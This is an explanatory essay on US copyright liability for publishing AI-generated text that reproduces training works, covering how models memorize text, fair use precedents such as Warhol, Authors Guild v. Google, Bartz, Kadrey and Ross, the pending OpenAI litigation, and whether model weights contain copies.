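# Copyright liability for publishing AI-generated text and code that reproduces training works

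## The copies made between training and publication, and the law that governs them

A language model is software that generates text or code on request. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta train these models on enormous collections of writing, much of it under copyright, and the models sometimes reproduce passages word for word or nearly so. Copyright gives the author of a text, or whoever has acquired the author's rights, control over who may copy and publish it. A person who publishes a chatbot's draft can therefore infringe the copyright in a work they have never seen.

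Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, count more than a hundred lawsuits over such models pending in American courts. Most concern training, but an increasing number concern the models' outputs. (Mark Lemley, a law professor, has represented AI developers in some of those cases; Feder Cooper is a computer scientist.) As of July 2026, according to the law firm Clifford Chance's *AI and copyright*, no US court had reached a final decision on liability, even at the trial level. The news publishers' claims against OpenAI cover 10.8 million works. In early November, the publishers were still awaiting a ruling on summary judgment, a decision without a trial, according to Rijo (2026), *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*.

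Suppose a company asks a chatbot for an article and publishes the resulting 900 words on its website. About a quarter of them, 220 words, match an earlier newspaper article that nobody at the company has read. Copies of the newspaper's text may exist in four places: the dataset on which the developer trained the model, the model's weights, the chatbot's output, and the published article. Different people act at each point. Clifford Chance found that courts and commentators have mostly analysed training, the trained model and the outputs as separate acts, although some courts have entertained arguments that treat them as a single process.

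### The training dataset

A company that trains a model on newspaper articles must first obtain them, often by downloading web pages in bulk. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025), the company then copies the text each time it moves the files between storage systems, converts them to other formats, or makes filtered or modified subsets. It has still made these copies even if it later deletes the files. Most of those who answered the Office's call for comments agreed, or did not dispute, that this stage involves the copyright owner's right of reproduction.

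Training adds further copies. The developer loads the dataset onto fast storage, and the training software holds pieces of it in memory while processing them in batches. The pieces in memory may be too short-lived to count as copies under the statute, which requires "more than transitory duration". One US appeals court found a copy where a program stayed in a computer's memory long enough for a technician to use it to diagnose faults, while another found none where a buffer held each piece of a television stream for no more than 1.2 seconds. The question may matter little, because the developer's disks also hold lasting copies of the same text.

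### The weights

A trained model consists of billions of numbers called weights, which start out random. The training software splits each text into tokens (words, pieces of words or punctuation marks, each with its own number), and the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The software compares this prediction with the actual next token, then adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more probable. The U.S. Copyright Office uses the example of a sentence from *Pride and Prejudice* that begins "There are few people in England", where the adjustment makes "people" more likely to follow "there are few". The software repeats this step for each later token in the passage, and then for the rest of the dataset.

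This procedure mostly adjusts the weights to reflect general regularities of language, and it does not save the newspaper article as a separate file. But it has no built-in limit on how specific a regularity may be. Sometimes the adjustments make one sequence of tokens far more probable than any alternative, and this happens more often when the dataset contains many duplicates of a text. Researchers call this memorization, meaning that the weights encode a specific training text strongly enough for the model to reproduce it. Lemley and Cooper think the term is unfortunate because it suggests a student preparing for an exam, and they use it only in the technical sense.

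The weights therefore hold a copy of the newspaper article only if the model has memorized it. Google told the U.S. Copyright Office that a model contains no copy of its training data, while OpenAI conceded that memorization happens but called it a rare bug. US courts have not yet decided whether memorizing a text makes the weights a "copy" in the legal sense. The answer will matter to people other than the developer, because some companies let anyone download their weights. Hugging Face, a site that hosts models, counted more than six million downloads of one version of Meta's Llama 3 in a single month, according to the Copyright Office.

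### The output

Another copy may come into being when somebody uses the model. The provider is the company that offers the model to users as a service. It is often the developer, though a provider can also run a model that another company trained. The user types a request, called a prompt, and the text of the answer comes about in four steps:

1. The provider's system converts the prompt into tokens.
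2. From its weights, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the tokens so far.
3. A decoding procedure picks one token.
4. The system adds that token to the text and returns to step 2, until the answer is complete.

Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so in principle the same prompt yields the same text every time. Many systems instead choose at random from the more probable tokens, so they may follow "Harry" with "Potter" on one run and "Truman" on the next.

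Lemley and Cooper ran the greedy procedure on Llama 3.1 70B, a model whose weights Meta has released, with the prompt "Mr. and Mrs. Durs", which stops partway through a surname. At each step the model gave a very high probability to the token that comes next in *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, and after several steps it had generated the opening of the book verbatim. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) reports that the same model generated a near-exact copy of the whole book from its first few words, using another deterministic decoding procedure. The copy matched the reference text at 99.2 per cent, and most of the differences were in formatting or between American and British spelling.

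Luck does not explain a match of that length. The probability that a model generates a given passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each taken in the light of the tokens before it:

P(passage) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

The probability of producing an exact passage falls quickly with its length. Even if a model gave every correct token a probability of 90 per cent, it would produce a particular run of 50 tokens only about once in 200 attempts (0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.5%), and a particular run of 100 about once in 38,000. A long exact passage appears regularly only when nearly every token in it is close to certain, and with text from the training data that almost always means the model has memorized it.

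Getting a model to output a memorized text is called extraction. Researchers rely on it because they generally cannot find a particular text by inspecting the weights. A successful extraction is good evidence that the model memorized the text, but a failed one is much weaker evidence that it did not. Lemley and Cooper tried the same approach on Richard Kadrey's novel *Sandman Slim*, which was also in Llama's training data. The output differed from the novel but included the hero's name, which was not in their prompt. Another prompt or method might have extracted more. Even so, the two novels show that results depend heavily on the individual work. Cooper and colleagues tested 14 models on 200 books and found that most of the models had not memorized most of the books.

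Nobody at the company in the example was trying to extract training text. Some researchers call unintended reproduction "regurgitation," and how often it happens is poorly understood. The 220 words also may not have come from the model's weights. Many chatbots search the web while they answer and add the pages they find to the model's prompt, a technique known as retrieval-augmented generation. The newspaper's text may have been copied from a live web page this way, without the model having memorized it. Providers also use filters that can block a memorized passage before the user sees it, though the U.S. Copyright Office considers none of these safeguards infallible.

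### The published article and the owner's rights

The company makes another copy when it moves the draft from the chat window to its website. It is then not only a user but also a redistributor, which means anyone who publishes, sells or passes on an output.

The owner's exclusive rights stand in the U.S. Code's *Title 17—Copyrights § 106*. Four of them bear most directly on written text:

- to reproduce the work in copies;
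- to prepare derivative works, which are works based on the original, such as a translation or an abridgement;
- to distribute copies to the public, by sale, rental or lending, for instance;
- to display the work publicly.

A House committee report printed beneath the section explains its terms. Reproduction covers copying the work "in whole or in any substantial part", whether by exact duplication or by imitation. Merely showing a work on a screen is not reproduction, though it can be display. A transmission counts as public even if its audience receives it in separate places and at different times, as the readers of a website do.

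| Copy | Who acts | Rights it may touch |
|---|---|---|
| Training copies | Developer | Reproduction; adaptation, if the developer abridges or rewrites the text |
| Memorized text in the weights, if any | Developer, and anyone who later copies the weights | Reproduction; adaptation |
| Output | Provider's system, at the user's prompt | Reproduction; adaptation; possibly display |
| Published article | Redistributor | Reproduction; adaptation; distribution; display |

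Breaching any one of these rights is enough for infringement. The House report explains that a printer who makes copies infringes even if he sells none, and a retailer who sells copies infringes even if he had no part in making them. Like the retailer, the company may be liable for publishing the output, regardless of who legally counts as its maker.

### What the newspaper must prove

A plaintiff must prove ownership of a valid copyright and copying of the work's original elements. The Supreme Court set out this test in *Feist v. Rural Telephone* in 1991, and the Ninth Circuit's *17.5 Copyright Infringement*, a model instruction for juries in the western states, repeats it. "Copying" here is shorthand for infringing any of the copyright owner's exclusive rights. Under the Ninth Circuit's *17.1 Preliminary Instruction*, jurors apply the ordinary civil standard of proof and must find it more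 probable than not that the plaintiff owns the copyright, that the defendant copied protected elements, and that the defendant caused the infringement.

The newspaper could fail to prove ownership if a news agency had supplied the article and kept the rights. The second element is harder to decide. Copyright protects an author's expression but not facts or ideas, so the newspaper has no claim merely because the company's article reports the same events. If the 220 words are mostly quotations from an official's speech, they are not the newspaper's expression either. If they are the reporter's own sentences, the newspaper must still show that the match resulted from copying and that enough was copied to infringe, which US courts judge by a test called substantial similarity.

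The company's ignorance of the copying is not a defense. In *Williams v. Gaye* (2018), a dispute over Marvin Gaye's song "Got To Give It Up", the Ninth Circuit upheld a jury instruction that copyright infringement does not require scienter, or guilty knowledge. The jury still had to find access to the earlier work and substantial similarity. A human writer usually has access if they had a chance to read or hear the original. Here the text may have reached the company through the model, so the company may have copied it even if no employee read the newspaper. What the company knew can still affect the damages.

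### Fair use as a defence

A defendant who has copied protected expression may still escape liability by showing fair use. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 17—Copyrights § 107*, a fair use for purposes such as criticism, comment, news reporting, teaching, scholarship or research is not an infringement. A court deciding whether a use is fair must consider at least four factors:

1. the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial or for nonprofit education;
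2. the nature of the copyrighted work;
3. how much of the work the defendant used, and how substantial that portion was, in relation to the whole;
4. the effect of the use on the potential market for the work or on its value.

Fair use is an affirmative defence, so once the newspaper proves ownership and copying, the company must prove that its use was fair. There is no formula for weighing the four factors. The House report on the section calls the doctrine an "equitable rule of reason" and says courts should decide each case on its own facts. A commercial purpose counts against a defendant but is not decisive, and the statute does not set a number of words that anyone may safely copy.

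The fair use factors apply to a particular use of a work. In *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith* (2023), the Supreme Court examined the Foundation's licensing of a Warhol portrait to a magazine, not Warhol's creation of the portrait from Lynn Goldsmith's photograph decades earlier. The Court held that the same copying may be fair for one purpose and unfair for another. The U.S. Copyright Office concludes that each use of a work during AI development and deployment therefore needs its own analysis. Two federal judges held in 2025 that training language models on books could be fair use, but those rulings concerned developers' use of their training copies. An output that repeats a work is judged separately, and Cooper and colleagues consider it less likely to be fair use.

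## Why training can be fair use while an output is not

Suppose the newspaper sues the developer for copying its article into a training dataset, and also sues the company that published the 220 matching words. Both defendants plead fair use. A court could accept the developer's defence and reject the company's without contradicting itself:

1. The court applies the four factors to the particular use that the plaintiff calls an infringement.
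2. Copying an article into a training dataset is one use, and publishing a text that repeats the article is another.
3. The developer makes its copy so that software can compute statistical relationships between tokens. No reader sees that copy.
4. An output that repeats the article gives people the reporter's sentences to read, which is what the newspaper published them for.
5. The first factor, the purpose of the use, can therefore favour the developer and count against the company. The fourth factor, market harm, will often go the same way, because a reader can replace the newspaper with a repeated article but not with a file in a training dataset.

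Most of the dispute is over steps 2 and 3. A court might see training and outputs as parts of one commercial project, or it might decide that the developer copies journalism to sell something that serves the same purpose.

### The rule from the Warhol case

Step 1 rests on *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith*. Goldsmith photographed the musician Prince in 1981. Three years later, *Vanity Fair* paid her $400 to let an artist base a single illustration on the photograph. The artist, Andy Warhol, made that illustration and fifteen more pictures. When Prince died in 2016, the magazine's parent company put one of the other pictures, an orange silkscreen, on the cover of a commemorative issue. It paid the Foundation $10,000 to use the picture and paid Goldsmith nothing.

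The Supreme Court considered only the 2016 licence. The silkscreen and the photograph served much the same purpose there, since either could be used as a portrait of Prince in a magazine about him. The Foundation also charged for the use. The first factor therefore favoured Goldsmith. Justice Gorsuch wrote separately that showing one of Warhol's pictures in a nonprofit museum might well be fair use.

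Lawyers call a use transformative if it has a further purpose or a different character from the original. The word is not in the statute; the Supreme Court adopted it in *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose* (1994), a case about a rap parody of "Oh, Pretty Woman". In *Warhol*, the Court treated transformativeness as a matter of degree, so a slight difference in purpose may not outweigh a commercial motive.

The U.S. Department of Justice argues in its *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026), filed in the litigation against OpenAI, that training is an extreme case of transformation. It reasons that a developer copies articles to build an interactive model, whereas a newspaper publishes them to inform or entertain readers. The department accepts that an output may not be transformative if the model reconstructs an original work and passes it on. It also points to older cases that assessed each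 use separately. In 1984, for example, the Supreme Court held that people could record television programmes for private use, but stressed that selling or publicly showing the same recordings might be different.

### Scanning whole books to show snippets

The closest appellate precedent developers have is *Authors Guild v. Google*, which the Second Circuit (the federal appeals court for New York, Connecticut and Vermont) decided in 2015. Google had scanned more than 20 million library books in full without asking the authors, and it let anyone search the full text. For most books in copyright, Google reported how often the search term appeared and displayed up to three snippets, each about an eighth of a page.

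Google had designed the display so that nobody could piece a book together from it. Google permanently blocked one snippet on every page and one whole page in ten, and showed no snippets from books such as dictionaries and cookbooks, where a single snippet might be all a reader wanted. After weeks of searching, the plaintiffs' researchers had recovered at most 16 per cent of a book, in scattered fragments.

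The Second Circuit separately considered the search function, the snippets and the digital copies that Google gave to participating libraries, and found all three fair. Search let people find which books contained a term, which the books themselves could not do. Google had copied entire works, which would normally count against it under the third fair use factor, but the court was more concerned with how much the public could obtain as a substitute for the book than with how much Google copied.

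The court also accepted that authors would lose some sales because of snippets. A student who needs the year in which Franklin Roosevelt caught polio can find it in a snippet and skip the biography. That loss did not help the authors' case, because the student takes only a fact.

AI developers rely on this decision because they also copy whole works for a purpose other than reading. It helps them less when a model reproduces long passages, because the Second Circuit approved the snippet display largely because Google had limited it. If Google had shown whole chapters, the display would probably not have been fair use, and Google could not have defended scans made for that purpose by pointing to its search function. Scans made only for search could still have been fair.

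### Bartz and Kadrey

Two federal judges in San Francisco applied these precedents to language models in June 2025, two days apart. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, three authors sued the company that makes the Claude models. Anthropic had bought millions of printed books, cut off their bindings and scanned them. It had also downloaded more than seven million books from pirate sites. It kept the files in a permanent central library and used parts of it for training.

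Judge William Alsup ruled on these acts separately. He held that training was fair use, calling it "transformative—spectacularly so". Scanning the purchased books was also fair use, because Anthropic only replaced each printed copy with a more convenient digital one and did not share it. Building the pirated library was not fair use, because Anthropic could have bought the books and meant to keep them whether or not it ever trained a model on them. Making some later copies for a fair purpose did not excuse pirating the books. Anthropic settled the claim over the library before trial.

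Alsup also doubted that a developer could justify downloading a book from a pirate site, even if it used the book only for training and then deleted it. The law professor Edward Lee disagrees. He testified to a Senate committee that this suggestion was among several controversial passages that were "just dicta", meaning remarks that the decision did not need and later courts need not follow (Lee, 2025).

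The *Bartz* plaintiffs did not allege that Claude had given any user an infringing copy of their books. Anthropic ran filters between the model and its users, which Alsup likened to Google's limits on snippets. He assumed that the models had retained compressed copies of the plaintiffs' books, and still found the training fair. He wrote that if infringing text had reached users, the plaintiffs would have had a different case. He did not say whether they would then have won on training or only on the outputs.

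*Kadrey v. Meta*, in which thirteen authors sued Meta over the training of its Llama models, had a fuller record on outputs. Even with prompts designed to draw out training text, experts could not get Llama to produce more than about 50 words from any of the plaintiffs' books. Judge Vince Chhabria concluded that nobody could use the model to read those books, and granted Meta summary judgment on its copying for training.

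Richard Kadrey, the first-named plaintiff, wrote *Sandman Slim*, the novel that Lemley and Cooper failed to extract from Llama. A model in the same family returned almost all of the first Harry Potter book, but J. K. Rowling was not a plaintiff. If she had been, Chhabria would have seen very different test results and probably would not have dismissed the point about reproduction so quickly. The finding in *Kadrey* concerns thirteen authors' books and is weak evidence of what Llama does with other writers' books.

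### Harm from outputs that copy nothing

Chhabria ruled for Meta but wrote much of his opinion against it. He thought the strongest objection to training was what he called market dilution, or indirect substitution, which the authors had barely raised. A model trained on novels lets people generate an enormous number of new ones, and these may take sales from human writers even though none of them copies a protected sentence. This might do little to a famous novelist but prevent the next Agatha Christie from being noticed. The authors lost because they had offered no meaningful evidence of such harm. Chhabria expected that in other cases developers would generally have to pay for the works they train on.

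Alsup had rejected a similar complaint, comparing it to objecting to teaching schoolchildren to write well because they might later write competing books. Chhabria thought the comparison did not fit because schoolchildren cannot produce countless books with almost no time or effort.

The dilution theory weakens the separation between training and outputs, because a lawful output can count against the developer's fair use defence for training. The theory does not make the output itself unlawful. A company that publishes a chatbot's original detective story does not infringe copyright merely because the story competes with other detective stories.

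The U.S. Department of Justice disputes the theory of indirect dilution, arguing that copyright does not cover a genre, so competition from works that share only a genre is not a harm under the fourth factor. It also accuses Chhabria of treating training and outputs as one continuous use, and then finding a substitute even though no output resembled the plaintiffs' work. The government gives the example of Joan Didion, who as a teenager typed out Ernest Hemingway's stories to learn how his sentences worked. It argues that if practising and publishing were a single use, she would have owed Hemingway something for every piece she later published. Chhabria acknowledged that no court had previously decided a case on the basis of indirect dilution.

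The U.S. Copyright Office had taken the same position a month before he ruled, in its May 2025 report on training. The Office acknowledged that this was uncharted territory but saw no reason to read the fourth factor as limited to competition from similar works. The Department of Justice replies that the report deserves no deference and overlooks the use-by-use rule.

The statute's wording is broad enough to cover market dilution, but courts have traditionally asked whether a use supplies a substitute for the plaintiff's own expression, and losing sales to a flood of unrelated novels is a different kind of harm. Dilution would also be difficult to prove. An author would need to show that AI-generated books reduced sales, and that the developer's copying of protected works made those books possible. The second point is hard to show because a model trained only on licensed books and public-domain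 works might flood the same market.

### The Ross decision

The first appeals court to rule on AI training decided against the company that had trained the AI. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a database of court opinions with summaries called headnotes, each stating a legal point from the opinion. ROSS Intelligence, a start-up, used 2,243 of these headnotes to help train a rival search engine. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026) of the Third Circuit called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". The court, whose territory includes Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, held on 29 September 2026 that the headnotes were original enough for copyright and that ROSS's use of them was not fair.

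ROSS needed examples of legal questions paired with good and bad answers. A contractor and its subcontractor wrote about 25,000 memos, each with one question and four to six passages from court opinions, which they graded as great, good, topical or irrelevant. They used thousands of headnotes to frame the questions, and the "great" answers were most often the passages that Westlaw had linked to those headnotes. ROSS then converted the memos into machine-readable form and trained its software on them.

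A lawyer typed a question in plain English into ROSS's finished tool, and it returned passages from about ten million judicial opinions, which nobody owns. It did not display headnotes. ROSS therefore asked the court whether fair use covered training a search engine that "produced only non-infringing outputs". ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence* reproduces the question.

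It did not, mainly because of what the search engine was for. According to *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026), the court reasoned that copying headnotes into training memos was arguably a slightly different use from showing them to lawyers. But Westlaw uses headnotes to help people find the relevant law, and ROSS used them to build a product that does the same. The court called the use "minimally transformative, at best".

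ROSS relied on *Authors Guild v. Google*, but the court distinguished that case because the products differed. Google's search engine served a different purpose from reading a book and could lead someone to buy it, while ROSS meant to replace Westlaw. ROSS advertised against Westlaw at similar prices, and some law firms switched. ROSS also cited cases in which software companies had copied code because they needed it to make programs work together, including the Supreme Court's 2021 decision in *Google v. Oracle*. The Third Circuit saw no such need. ROSS could have written its questions from the millions of free opinions it already had, but it used the headnotes because that was easier.

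The second factor slightly favoured ROSS because the headnotes were published and largely factual. The third and fourth favoured Thomson Reuters. ROSS had taken less than 0.1 per cent of Westlaw's 28 million headnotes, but on the third factor the court treated each headnote as a complete work and thought ROSS had copied more than it needed. The fourth favoured Thomson Reuters because ROSS planned to compete in Westlaw's market.

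Courts can treat outputs differently under the third fair use factor. The trial judge, Stephanos Bibas, ruled against ROSS in 2025 but found that this factor favored it because no headnotes reached its users, according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit. His reasoning resembles that in *Authors Guild v. Google*. The appeals court focused more on whether ROSS had needed to take the headnotes at all. A developer with the same evidence that its outputs don't reproduce training works could therefore win on this factor in one court and lose on it in another.

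The Third Circuit distinguished ROSS's tool, which could only return existing passages, from generative AI, which it described as AI that creates new expression. Bibas had drawn the same distinction in 2025, writing that "only non-generative AI is before me today". But Matthew Sag, an Emory University law professor who has written about copying for computer analysis for more than fifteen years, found the distinction murky in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)* (2025).

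Developers of language models can point to real differences between a general chatbot and ROSS's product. A general chatbot drafts emails, translates and writes code, and few of these tasks serve the purpose of a newspaper or a novel. ROSS's product had a single purpose, which was the same as Westlaw's. But the fact that a model writes new sentences does not explain why its purpose should matter less. If ROSS had trained a chatbot on headnotes to answer legal questions in its own words, most of the Third Circuit's reasoning would still apply. The same may be true of a news chatbot trained on journalism and sold to newspaper readers.

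Commentators disagree about how broadly the decision will apply. Madigan (2026), writing for a trade group of copyright owners, argues in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* that the court's fair use analysis should worry those defendants. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) criticises the court on fair use and on merger, the doctrine that denies protection to wording when an idea can be expressed in only a few ways. Copyright lawyers expect parties in the pending cases to test the reasoning almost at once, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*.

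### Whether copying in outputs can undo the defence for training

In *Ross*, the training was not fair use even though the outputs did not reproduce the training texts. No appeals court has yet ruled on the reverse case, in which training would otherwise be fair use but the model often reproduces its training texts.

The U.S. Department of Justice argues that outputs that copy training works should not affect whether training is fair use. The owner can sue over each output, and a ruling on one "should not bear on the transformative nature" of training or on any other part of the fair use analysis. The department calls copied outputs anomalous and says a tiny share of them could not justify an order stopping training or damages large enough to threaten it.

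The same filing separates training from outputs less strictly when it reaches the third factor. The government uses the Second Circuit's test of how much text becomes accessible to the public. It argues that training reveals nothing, then adds that at most a very small fraction of outputs would reveal protected material. That fraction would not matter if outputs were irrelevant, so the addition suggests that the government's lawyers see some risk that a court will take outputs into account.

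Sag (2026), in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag*, only partly separates the question of training from the question of outputs. (An amicus brief comes from someone who is not a party to the case.) Sag supports neither side in the OpenAI litigation but considers the training highly transformative. He also argues that a court should measure transformativeness "by outputs under realistic conditions". As he reads the precedents, technical copying is fair when it does not communicate the author's original expression to a new audience and causes no significant market harm. A model that regularly reproduced the original expression for its users would not meet that description.

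The word "realistic" matters because researchers and ordinary users prompt models differently. Few people prompt a chatbot the way Cooper and colleagues prompted Llama in the study Sag cites in this part of the brief. Under Sag's test, a court would presumably learn less from a successful extraction than from a sample of real conversations, such as the 20 million chats in the OpenAI litigation that yielded 24 matches. The test could also hurt a developer, since good intentions and a filter would not help much if ordinary prompts kept producing memorized pages.

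The Copyright Office's report is closer to Sag's view than to the government's. The Office thought that training a general model on a large and varied dataset would often be transformative, but that the degree depended on what the model did and how the developer deployed it. It considered training for research likely to be fair when the model had no means of reproducing the works in its outputs. It thought that commercial training on vast numbers of works, to produce material that competes with them, went beyond established fair use, especially where the developer had obtained the works illegally. In the Office's view, copying entire works counts less heavily against developers under the third factor if their guardrails effectively prevent the model from outputting protected text.

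Frequent copying in a model's outputs would probably hurt the developer's fair use defense least under the first factor. A developer who wants a general-purpose model still has that purpose when the model sometimes repeats a page, just as a photocopier manufacturer's purpose does not become piracy because some customers copy books. The comparison weakens if the developer knows that users come for the copied text and does nothing about it. The defense is more vulnerable under the third and fourth factors, because the justification for copying whole works is that little of them reaches the public. Each long passage that does reach the public weakens that justification.

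The overall rate of copying is a poor measure of this harm because fair use concerns a particular work. A model that almost never repeats its training data may still reliably reproduce one novel for anyone who asks. The novel's copyright owner would have a serious argument about substitution, even if only one answer in a billion reproduced the book. By contrast, stray sentences copied from thousands of articles might not replace any of those articles. A court that takes outputs into account should therefore consider which works are reproduced, at what length, and whether ordinary users write the kind of prompts that were used.

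On any of these views, the defence for training does not cover the person who publishes an output. If a court excuses the developer's copy of the newspaper article because no one reads that copy, a company that shows 220 words of the article on its public website cannot rely on the same reason.

### The pending decision on OpenAI

The largest test of these arguments is *In re OpenAI*, in the federal trial court in Manhattan. The Authors Guild sued OpenAI in September 2023, and the *New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft that December. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) recounts how a dozen similar cases came together before Judge Sidney Stein in April 2025. The companies say their models learn from the works and do not reproduce them, while the publishers say unlicensed copying has produced a competitor.

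Both sides asked Stein in September 2026 to decide fair use without a trial. The U.S. Department of Justice had filed its statement of interest on 1 September. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler believes this was the federal government's first direct intervention in the lawsuits over AI training. Besides its legal arguments, the department told Stein that compulsory licence fees would weaken American AI companies against foreign rivals and leave model-building to the few firms that could afford them. A statement of interest is not a source of law and does not bind the judge, as Revera's *US DOJ Backs OpenAI in Copyright Case* points out.

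The Copyright Alliance, the trade group for which Madigan writes, rejects the government's starting point. It argues in its brief that AI training serves no transformative purpose, and that such a purpose would not settle the case anyway. It also argues that *Warhol* has significantly undermined the older decisions on which OpenAI relies, and that *Authors Guild v. Google* was about something different. If the group is right, a developer needs a better reason for copying than that its software uses text in a new way. The weak point in this position is that both judges who ruled on language models in 2025 had to take *Warhol* into account and still found training highly transformative.

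Licensing is also disputed. The Copyright Alliance says that a robust market for training licences already exists, and its brief cites OpenAI's agreements with the Associated Press and the publisher Axel Springer, and Amazon's with the *New York Times*. If developers can buy permission, copying without it deprives owners of a fee. Sag answers that owners have no right to control a market for transformative uses, that developers bought some of these licences to get access or avoid a lawsuit, and that nobody could license content on the scale of the internet.

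Counting lost licence fees as harm to the owner risks circular reasoning, because the owner loses a fee only if the law requires a licence, which is what the court has to decide. Alsup and Chhabria both refused to count lost fees for training licences, partly for this reason. The Copyright Office would count them where a working licensing market exists.

Sag also disagrees with *Bartz* about pirated books. He weighs the source of the training material under the fourth factor instead of treating it as a separate use that can infringe by itself. Under Alsup's approach, a developer may win on training and still face a trial over the files it trained on. Sag would count the pirated source against the developer's fair use defence, which may still succeed overall. The Copyright Alliance wants knowing use of pirated material to weigh heavily against fair use.

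Sag calls the harms of market dilution speculative, collective and a poor fit for a law of individual rights, but he accepts that indirect substitution may count in appropriate circumstances. Several other briefs also attack the dilution theory, according to Rijo, and OpenAI has quoted 20 supporting briefs in its argument.

On 6 November Stein allowed 56 amicus briefs, and five days later Hendrix still described the fair use question as one the judge would soon take up. Stein's court is in the Second Circuit, so he must follow *Authors Guild v. Google*, except where *Warhol* has displaced it. He may find *Bartz*, *Kadrey* or *Ross* persuasive, but none binds him.

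## Deciding whether the model itself contains a copy

The company that published the 220 words used an online chatbot and never held the model's weights. If it had downloaded an open model to its own server, the download itself might have infringed copyright. Lemley and Cooper explain that if the weights contain a copy of a novel in the legal sense, anyone who copies the weights also copies the novel. That is prima facie infringement, meaning infringement unless a defence excuses it, even if the model never outputs any of the novel.

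The rule would affect open models most. OpenAI and Anthropic probably hold many internal copies of their proprietary models, but they do not publish the weights. Meta publishes the weights of its Llama models, so it could be liable for distributing copies of the novel as well as for making them, and each person who downloads the weights would make another copy. The U.S. Copyright Office agrees that copying weights can infringe even if the person copying them did not help train the model. Cooper and colleagues see no good policy reason to treat open models more harshly than closed ones, but a strict reading of the law may have that effect.

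A model is not an infringing copy if its weights only hold information that helps it produce the text on request, though the output may still infringe. No US court has decided whether weights hold only such information or contain a copy of the text. Courts in Munich and London reached opposite results in November 2025, on different models and evidence.

### What counts as fixed

Under the Copyright Act, a copy is a material object in which a work is fixed, and from which people can perceive, reproduce or communicate the work, directly or with the help of a machine. To be fixed, the work must be embodied in the object stably enough for people to do this for more than a transitory time. A server's disk is a material object, and the weights stored on it stay the same unless somebody trains the model further. It is harder to decide whether those weights contain a work from the training data,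 or whether the model generates the text anew each time.

The statute's wording cannot settle whether a model contains a copy. Its definition of "fixed" covers only an embodiment made "by or under the authority of the author". Read literally, this would mean that an unauthorised reproduction does not count as a copy, so nobody could infringe copyright by making one. Courts have ignored the problem, or perhaps never noticed it. Lemley and Cooper raise it to show that judges will have to reason from the law's purpose and from older technologies.

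The format of the stored work matters little. A JPEG file represents a photograph as coefficients for cosine waves and discards some detail, but it is still at least a partial copy of the photograph. However, a JPEG produces the same picture every time someone opens it, whereas a language model may produce a different text on every run. US courts have rarely had to consider whether a work that appears only on some attempts is fixed.

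### Comparisons with software, games and a word processor

Lemley and Cooper look for the nearest precedents, such as compiled software. A program called a compiler translates a programmer's source code into machine code that looks nothing like the original. But the translation is predictable, and the machine code reliably does what the programmer wrote.

Video games are less predictable, because what appears on screen depends on the player. In *Stern Electronics v. Kaufman* (1982), the Second Circuit still found a game's display fixed, since many of its sights and sounds recurred every time someone played. In *Micro Star v. FormGen* (1998), the Ninth Circuit held that new map files for a game infringed, because they instructed the game to assemble its stored images into new levels. In both cases, the game contained the fixed material that appeared on screen. *No Man's Sky* is a harder case,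 because it generates planets partly at random when a player arrives at them. Lemley and Cooper expect a court would say those planets did not exist in the game beforehand.

The most useful of the three tests is how much of the text the user must supply. Microsoft Word contains every letter in the Harry Potter books, but a user would have to type a book in to get it out. With a filing system, a user can retrieve a stored document with just its file name. Llama 3.1 70B generated the first Harry Potter book from only a few opening words, so it is much more like a filing system than a word processor.

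### Works that come out easily, rarely or never

From these comparisons, Lemley and Cooper divide training works into three classes. The first consists of works that a model reliably reproduces from a simple prompt. Given any 50 tokens of the Harry Potter book, Llama 3.1 70B has a more than 95 per cent probability of continuing with the exact next 50. Lemley and Cooper think a court would probably find a copy in the model, or at least "near-perfect blueprints" for making one.

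This class also includes some works that the model has memorized less strongly. A passage with a probability of only 0.1 per cent may still be the model's most likely continuation. If so, it will often be returned by beam search, a deterministic procedure that follows several likely continuations at once and keeps the most probable. The model doesn't have to reproduce the whole book, because a copy of more than a trivial amount of protected expression can infringe. A standard copyright notice would not count, although models often memorize it because it appears in so many books.

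In the second class, deterministic procedures fail, and a researcher must run a prompt hundreds or thousands of times before the text appears. Lemley and Cooper picture the model as an enormous tree that branches at every token. If one run in 1,000 reproduces a novel, the other 999 produce other texts. Nobody would say that the model had stored all of those in advance, because a file small enough for one computer would then contain more texts than there are atoms in the observable universe. They argue that if the model generates the other 999 as it runs, it generates the novel that way too, from ingredients held in its weights, and that "a collection of ingredients is not an end product".

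Lemley and Cooper also give the best reason to doubt this. The novel's text might have a probability of one in 1,000, while each of the other 999 texts has a probability of one in 100 million. Another 1,000 runs would probably return the novel again, but the other 999 texts would be new. Training on the novel put something in the weights that makes the novel 100,000 times more likely than any of the other texts. Lemley and Cooper call their conclusion tentative.

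The third class consists of works, such as *Sandman Slim*, that the model does not reproduce even after thousands or tens of thousands of attempts. As far as current methods can show, the model contains no copy of them in any meaningful legal sense.

On this approach, a model contains a copy of a work only if someone can extract the work with relatively little effort, and the copyright owner has to prove this for each model and each work. Sag likewise warns in *The Fallacy of Compression* that finding one memorized work does not prove that a model has memorized others to a similar degree.

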